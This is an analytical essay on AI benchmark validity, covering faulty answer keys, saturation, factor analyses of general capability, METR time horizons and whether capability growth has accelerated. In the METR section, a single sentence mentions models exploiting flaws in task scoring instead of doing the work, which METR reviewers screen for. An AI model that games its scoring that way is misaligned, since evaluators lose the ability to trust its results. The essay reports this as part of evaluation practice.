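OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked the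 fixes for two more.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes, which it had apparently seen in training. If a model scored 80.9% and 31 of its successes were on faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. So models probably had more room for real improvement than the 84% ceiling suggests, but a higher score could also have come from better recall of the answers.

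OpenAI has a stake in which coding benchmarks are used, but Epoch AI now also labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed on its page for the benchmark. An earlier estimate was that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in coding had nearly stopped. But SWE-bench Pro is also a flawed measure of that progress. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after the audit found about 30% of the tasks broken.

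### False mastery and faulty questions

A score near the top can also hide important failures. When about 5% of the answers in a key are known to be wrong, people may treat a model that scores 95% as perfect and attribute all its errors to the key.

Two models can both score 95% on a test with 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, even if one is less reliable. Model A might answer all 950 sound questions correctly and fail the faulty ones, while model B answers 930 sound questions correctly and happens to match the answer key on 20 faulty ones. B then fails about one sound question in 48, which could be a serious problem for someone who wants to use it thousands of times a day without checking its work.

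In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden failures by cleaning up fifteen popular benchmarks. They found that the best models of early 2025 still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary math word problems. Cleaning can also change how models rank. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the revision.

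Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses models' answers to find the suspicious ones. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do well on any given question. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass may therefore be flawed. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious in each.

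The answer key for a GSM8K question about four girls raising money for a carnival gives the total as $2,280, but the correct total is $2,180. On another question, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such grading faults can be far more common than wrong answer keys. Researchers found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, roughly 28 of them due to grading faults. The same benchmark could therefore have a very different error rate with different grading software.

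The method can also raise false alarms. A good question that needs an unusual skill may have an odd pattern of right and wrong answers, so a person still has to check it.

Stanford HAI's AI Index cites this work for the claim that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on a set of high-school math questions to 42% on GSM8K. The AI Index appears to have misread the original chart, where the numbers beside the bars are counts of invalid questions among the 50 that reviewers examined, as a post by the Stanford AI Lab confirms. The GSM8K figure is therefore 42 out of 50, or 84%, which Truong and colleagues report as their best result. The AI Index also lists 9%, 23% and 31% for other benchmarks, which are impossible with 50 questions because each question is worth 2%.

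Even the correct percentages describe the questions reviewers checked rather than whole benchmarks, and those questions were the ones most likely to be faulty. The reviewers found 42 invalid questions in the GSM8K sample of 997, so at least about 4% of the sample is invalid. An earlier revision marked 88 as invalid, or about 9%, although Truong and colleagues elsewhere give the rate as roughly 5%. Any of these rates is high enough to obscure the differences between models that score in the high nineties, but none is close to 42%.

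### A false tie between the leading models

Two models can also look equal because a test cannot detect the difference between them. This matters for the AI Index's prominent claim that the performance of the best models is converging. The main evidence for that claim comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. On an Elo scale, a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of the votes.

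Arena has no maximum score, but it can still stop distinguishing between models. If people mostly ask for things that every leading model does well, their votes will depend on tone and layout. The AI Index mentions research suggesting that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

Epoch AI's ECI, which adds harder benchmarks as they appear, shows a different pattern. The table compares each company's Arena rating with the ECI score of a model it released around the same time, which may not be the model that Arena rated.

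| Company | Arena rating, March 2026 | Model on the ECI | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| xAI | 1,495 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |
| Google | 1,494 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are within 3 points of each other, and their ranges overlap so much that a tie is plausible. xAI came second on Arena, but Grok 4.3 Beta, which it released a month later, was 9 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. That gap is nearly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the same scale.

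By June 2026 even the top three had spread out. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, about 6 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of the next lab on its own composite, the Intelligence Index. The two composites probably disagree about OpenAI because they contain different tests. Three tests of agents doing practical work make up half of the Intelligence Index by weight. On the largest of these, Claude Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,818 and GPT-5.5 had 1,531, so Claude Fable 5 would be expected to win about 84% of comparisons between them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

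These models' scores show that the leading labs had not settled into a lasting tie. They can't show that the March result was wrong, because the models are newer than the ones in the AI Index. The labs' order also kept changing, and in November Artificial Analysis reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had put OpenAI in second place.

The convergence claim is better supported when it refers to how long leads last. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Companies now overtake each other quickly, but a brief lead can still be large, and its size matters more than its duration to someone choosing a model today.

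The AI Index also reports that the top 15 models sometimes score within 3 points of each other on tests of tax, finance and legal work, though scores range from about 60% to 90% across these tests. The lower-scoring tests look stagnated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms. The models may share the same weaknesses, or the tests may have faults that limit every model's score.

### When saturation means that a task is solved

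A benchmark sometimes saturates because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, top scores clustered near the ceiling can be a sign of success.

MATH-500 is a plausible case, since the best model in the study missed only 4 of its 500 problems. Confirming this would require checking whether those four answers were really wrong and whether the model does as well on new problems of the same kind. The second check matters because the researchers who recorded the benchmark's properties noted test leakage. If the score held up, competition problems at this level could fairly be called solved, but the result would be much weaker evidence about mathematics in general.

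The acceptable failure rate also depends on the use. A model that answers every question correctly on a 500-question test could still fail as often as once in 170 similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is excellent for a homework helper but probably too high for software that calculates drug doses. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 questions would require about 30,000 questions with no failures.

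## What tables of benchmark scores say about general capability

If models have a general capability, those that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks have little in common. Researchers check this with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. One benchmark may be saturated or full of faulty questions, but a pattern across dozens of them is harder to dismiss. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, though the cause is much less clear.

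### Correlations, components and factors

This invented table shows four models and two tests.

| Model | Release year | Mathematics | Vision | Average | Mathematics minus vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |

The correlation between two tests ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other. Here it is 0.6. With more than two tests, researchers put the correlation for every pair into a grid called a correlation matrix.

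Principal component analysis replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as a single weighted sum can, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. In the invented table, the first component weights both tests equally, so it ranks the models by their average score, and it accounts for 80% of the variation. The second component is the difference between the two scores and accounts for the other 20%. Models A and C have different averages, but C and D have the same average and differ only in the second component.

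The first component's share depends on the number of tests as well as on the correlations. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With a correlation of 0.6, that is 80% for two tests but 64% for ten.

Factor analysis is a related method that looks for hidden abilities that could have produced the correlations. In its simplest form, it divides a model's score on test j into two parts:

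score = λg + u

In the model score = λg + u, g is a factor that all the tests share, λ (lambda) is the test's loading, or how strongly its score depends on g, and u is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the tests share nothing but g and the scores are standardized, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.42. If they correlate at 0.8, they have something else in common, and the analyst may add a second factor.

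Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, a common method, they run the same calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

### The evidence for one dominant factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain this. A single component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and typically for more of the variation in language models' scores.

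Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. The median was only a little higher for tests from the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for tests from different categories (0.68).

Other analyses find one large component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 common benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at two reasoning settings twice. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation, and the second component was smaller than random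 numbers would produce.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a lower share, with the first component accounting for about half the variation. Its table included video understanding and computer use as well as the usual science, mathematics and coding. Even so, all the main benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights on the first component, from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

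These percentages are a poor guide to how general AI is, because they depend heavily on the method. In Zhu's data, when the analysis extracts three factors, the first accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The figure rises to 90.2% with only one row for each underlying model, and to 94.5% with rank correlations instead of ordinary ones.

Studies also disagree on the number of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Later papers differ on how much of the variation this factor explains, with one giving 66% and another 85%. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies find different numbers of factors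 partly because the population of AI systems keeps changing. The number also depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Zhu cites a study of 60 models that used a looser rule and found eight.

A more practical test is whether a few scores can predict the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the others. The predictions were best when two numbers summarized each model, and half of them were within 4.6 points of the real score. Predicting from five well-chosen benchmarks gave a median error of 3.9 points. This is strong evidence that benchmarks overlap. An error of about 4 points is small enough to show roughly where a new model stands, but too large to rank the leading models, whose scores are often closer together than that.

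### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis, but the benchmarks with the largest weights on it formed a recognizable pattern.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
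| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The researcher who ran the analysis described this component as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

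A model's position on this component reflects how its agent scores compare with its mathematics and vision scores, so it doesn't measure skill at agent tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are both among the five lowest because they do relatively better at mathematics and vision, even though GPT-5 is far better overall.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found older Claude models at one end of their second component and competition mathematics at the other. But several of their agent benchmarks, mostly tests of web search, were on the same side as mathematics, unlike in the other analysis. "Agent tasks" may cover more than one skill, since a model can be good at operating a desktop and poor at web research.

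Even a table that passes the usual test for a single factor can contain more information than one number can hold. Zhu studied four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work or require a model to use tools over many steps. These did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and a similar one appeared for the other eight benchmarks. It appeared with linear prediction methods, which fit best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

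Benchmark totals hide which questions a model answered correctly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which every answer depends on two abilities:

P = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

This extends the item response formula from one ability to two: g, the general factor, and sₖ, which is specific to benchmark k. Each ability has its own discrimination. The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the specific abilities hardly changed, although the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, also rose. This suggests that a larger model usually scores higher on a reasoning benchmark because its general ability is higher, with little gain in the ability specific to that benchmark.

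Hardy and colleagues also found a possible trade-off. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and worse on the ability specific to MuSR, which asks for reasoning about long stories. They suggest that this kind of tuning may weaken flexible reasoning. The comparison is observational, and the estimate for MuSR was unstable across samples of questions, so the trade-off needs further testing. Many of the 4,000 entries in the sample are also modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so the results depend heavily on which models people chose to copy.

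The case for more than one ability becomes much stronger when people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and barely beat guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have the opposite profile. No single scale can put people above models on the first test and below them on the second. A four-axis version of the ECI handles this by giving each test taker four abilities:

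expected score = σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − b)

Each λ is the weight that a benchmark gives to one ability, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. But only 6% of the table's cells contain scores, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different axes. The runs gave consistent results only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The scores suggest that one axis is too few when people are included, but they aren't enough to establish that these four are the right ones.

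### Ceilings, gaps and missing skills

Two tests of the same ability can correlate imperfectly when scores on one are near the ceiling. Suppose four models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing else affects their scores. On an easy test with a difficulty of −2 they score 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%, and on a hard test with a difficulty of 5 they score 1%, 2%, 5% and 12%. The easy test mostly separates the two weakest models and the hard test mostly separates the two strongest, so the Pearson correlation between the tests is only 0.76. An analyst who saw only that correlation might conclude that the tests measure partly different skills.

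Rank correlations avoid the problem because both tests put the models in the same order. This may be why the first factor's share in Zhu's data rose so much when the analysis used ranks, and why it also rose, to 91.8%, when Zhu stretched out the scores near 0% and 100%. Some of the apparent variety in raw scores probably comes from the shape of the curve relating ability to score.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23% of the cells in their table, mostly for popular models on popular benchmarks. They filled in the rest with a formula that assumes two factors, so the completed table was bound to look as if it had two. When they used only the real scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the general factor. The second factor is less certain, because it may partly reflect which models were run on which benchmarks. One end of it has older benchmarks such as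 MBPP+, and the other has benchmarks from 2026 that few older models are likely to have been run on.

Sparse data can also hide real abilities. A formula with ten factors requires ten estimates for each model, and those estimates will be poor if most models have only a few dozen scores. The finding that two factors predict best therefore reflects how much detail the data can support and doesn't establish that models have only two abilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also examined smaller tables with no gaps, in which two components always explained over 90% of the variation. But the table with 13 benchmarks had only 6 models, which can't produce more than five components however many abilities they have.

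An analysis cannot reveal an ability that none of its tests measure. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark in the set that used images, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant the main analysis could not have revealed a separate factor for vision. Haznitrama and colleagues chose benchmarks that more than 100 models had taken, which favors the tests that developers already care about.

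The same researchers then gave ten models less common tests, adapted from ones psychologists use on people. In one, the model must choose the missing piece of a grid of shapes. Scores on this test had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the general factor may be weaker outside the usual tests. Scores on the whole set of less common tests, most of which were in text or had text versions, had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard average.

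### How much comes from time and size

Among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. A table that covers several years of AI models has the same problem, with release date in place of age. In the invented table at the start of this section, mathematics and vision scores correlate at 0.6, but within each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at vision. The positive correlation comes entirely from the 2026 models being better than the 2024 models at both.

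Epoch AI's scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

One remedy is to predict each score from the model's release date and analyze what is left, which compares models with others of their own time. Zhu found that this lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be between zero and about 33 points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive. Time therefore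 inflates the general factor but doesn't explain all of it, at least on these tests.

Model size may also explain part of the correlation between benchmark scores. Kearns studied 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning questions, which ranged from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which would mean it reflects how developers built the model rather than an ability.

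This objection is only partly convincing. If making a model larger improves its logic, its arithmetic and its grasp of sarcasm, then size is a cause of general improvement, and removing the effect of size removes some of that improvement from the analysis. Adjusting for release date has the same problem. Zhu points out that newer models have better data and training, so the gains associated with release date include real progress. Adjusted correlations are useful to a buyer choosing between this year's models, but not for judging how much models have improved since 2023.

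Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialization, as developers stopped following the same approach of building larger models and using more data. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, for models released after September 2024, but that group included only four models, too few for a statistical test.

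The fall from 92% to 77% has two simpler explanations. First, the earlier period lasted about twice as long as the later one, so its models differed more in overall level. Krakauer estimates that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 34 points a year, which would be about 37 points over the first period and 17 over the second. Second, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so more of them scored near the maximum on the easier tests. Both differences would weaken the correlations even if no developer had specialized.

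Krakauer also argues that improving one skill comes at the expense of another, but the evidence for this has a statistical flaw. The argument relies on the finding that, after removing the first component, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. Subtracting what the tests have in common forces the remainders to correlate negatively on average. Model A in the invented table has an average of 30, so if its mathematics score is 10 points above that average, its vision score must be 10 below. For five tests with equal weights and equal amounts of variation left over, the average correlation between the remainders must be −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Individual pairs may still be informative. For example, the remainders for MATH and GPQA-Diamond were positively correlated, which suggests that competition mathematics and graduate-level science share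 something beyond the general factor.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

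In the equation score = λg + u, g can stand for either an ability inside the model or the money and effort that its developer spent on every skill at once. In either case, a well-funded laboratory's best model would beat a small company's cheap one on most tests, even if both were released on the same day. Adjusting for release date therefore doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

Psychologists have had a version of this argument for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general intelligence if they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64% of the variation and look like a general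 ability.

Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have done well at many tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text from the web began to beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Their success could reflect a deep general ability, but it could also reflect many separate skills, since text from the web contains examples of those too.

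Epoch AI sees its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. By June 2026, however, Claude Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The scores can't show whether Anthropic had worked harder on mathematics or a general improvement had raised the score.

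A reliable second component rules out the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers can change only one thing, but not a milder version, in which a large shared ability sets the overall level and specialized training adds or subtracts a little. Hardy and colleagues' preferred structure has this milder form, but their general factor could equally result from broad training on many skills.

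Developers spend heavily on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would seem wasteful if one ability governed everything. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence against a single ability than its second component is, but still not decisive, since practice in one industry might help in others.

In the deep world, a gain in mathematics should come with gains in areas that nobody trained for, and a flat score probably means that the test is too easy, too hard or faulty. In the contingent world, a flat score may only mean that developers haven't yet invested in that area. Models there could still keep improving at nearly everything, but only as long as developers can pay for each improvement.

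Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, with no examples in the training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention than ones they pass, which could make the general factor seem weaker than it is. The puzzle test with the missing piece is roughly the kind of test Epoch AI suggests, but its images came from a public dataset, and a model may fail it because it misreads the shapes. A more direct approach is to train a model on one skill, change nothing else, and see which other scores move.

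## Rates of progress in different domains

If one general ability determined how well a model did everything, its skills should improve together, but skills that developers train separately could improve at very different speeds. Percentage scores are a poor way to compare those speeds because gains near a test's maximum score look small. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead compares tasks by how long they take people, a measure that can be used for fixing a bug, solving an algebra problem or doing a routine task on a desktop computer.

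### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it finds a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

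P = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a two-hour horizon would finish 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

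A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's abilities can be uneven even among software tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

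The human completion times are a weak point in METR's time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for errors in these times. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate the same. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the growth rate, but the reanalysis could not test for this.

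The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 update that enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. Although the models had not changed, the estimated doubling time of their time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

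Doublings of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve, a problem that affects every capability scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

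### A comparison of nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's own tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other domains followed the same trend, using public scores on nine existing benchmarks.

| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
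| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use was far behind mathematics and software but was improving about as fast. Its horizon was 50 times shorter, a gap of 5.6 doublings, which put it roughly two years behind at one doubling every four months. Self-driving was falling further behind, because a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

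These estimates are rough because METR had to estimate human times for the many benchmarks that had no measured ones. Where only an overall score was available, it also assumed that β was 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true β was much higher, so the assumption made progress look faster than it was. METR was especially unsure about OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

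Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the low horizon on OSWorld. The OSWorld paper found that they caused 75% of the failures it examined. A model that understood the task would still have failed if it clicked in the wrong place, so more accurate clicking could have raised its score a great deal without any improvement in planning. But inaccurate clicks might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models receive the underlying structure of a web page instead of a picture.

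The method works poorly on the video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be a poor measure of its ability. METR suspects that a question about a long film doesn't require more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip. To check whether the length of the relevant footage mattered more, METR ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 points for each doubling of that length, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

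The nine benchmarks are also a biased sample of what people do. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. People may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect models to improve soon, which would leave out the domains where progress is slowest.

The comparison is too old to show where computer use stands in late 2026, though METR's page on time horizons still referred readers to it in May 2026. If the horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026, but this is only a projection. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains would catch up or stall.

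### Did progress speed up everywhere?

Reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working before they answer, appeared in 2024. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up since then on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can always fit past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

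On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of a speed-up.

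One explanation for the exception is training focus. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. But WeirdML is also an automatically scored programming test, so checkable answers alone can't explain the difference. If training is the reason, the difference must depend on how closely the practice tasks resemble the test.

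The test's restrictions may also hide some progress. A model gets five attempts at submitting working code and can't use outside tools, while much of the recent progress has been in agents that run code, read the errors and try again. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with token budgets, described earlier, showed that tight limits can hide the difference between an old model and a new one. Running the same models on WeirdML with more attempts and better tools would test this explanation.

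The simplest explanation for the WeirdML V2 result is a lack of data. The benchmark covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning models, and Epoch AI's earliest forecast for it starts in January 2025, when reasoning models were already available. The straight-line forecast was therefore never tested across the change, as it was for the ECI, where forecasts start in June 2024. This makes the WeirdML result weak evidence that any domain missed the speed-up. The evidence for a general speed-up is also weak, because the three measures that did speed up draw mostly on programming and mathematics.

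Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. In late 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the scores by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change that year, then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning causes the speed-up, it should appear when each company adopts the method, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted it later.

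METR has a different explanation for Anthropic's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the company found that progress on an internal version of the ECI had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the continuing speed to AI systems doing research, but the published report omits its reasons. The index would rise faster under either explanation, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

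### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding open-ended tasks and tasks expected to take people far longer than those in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

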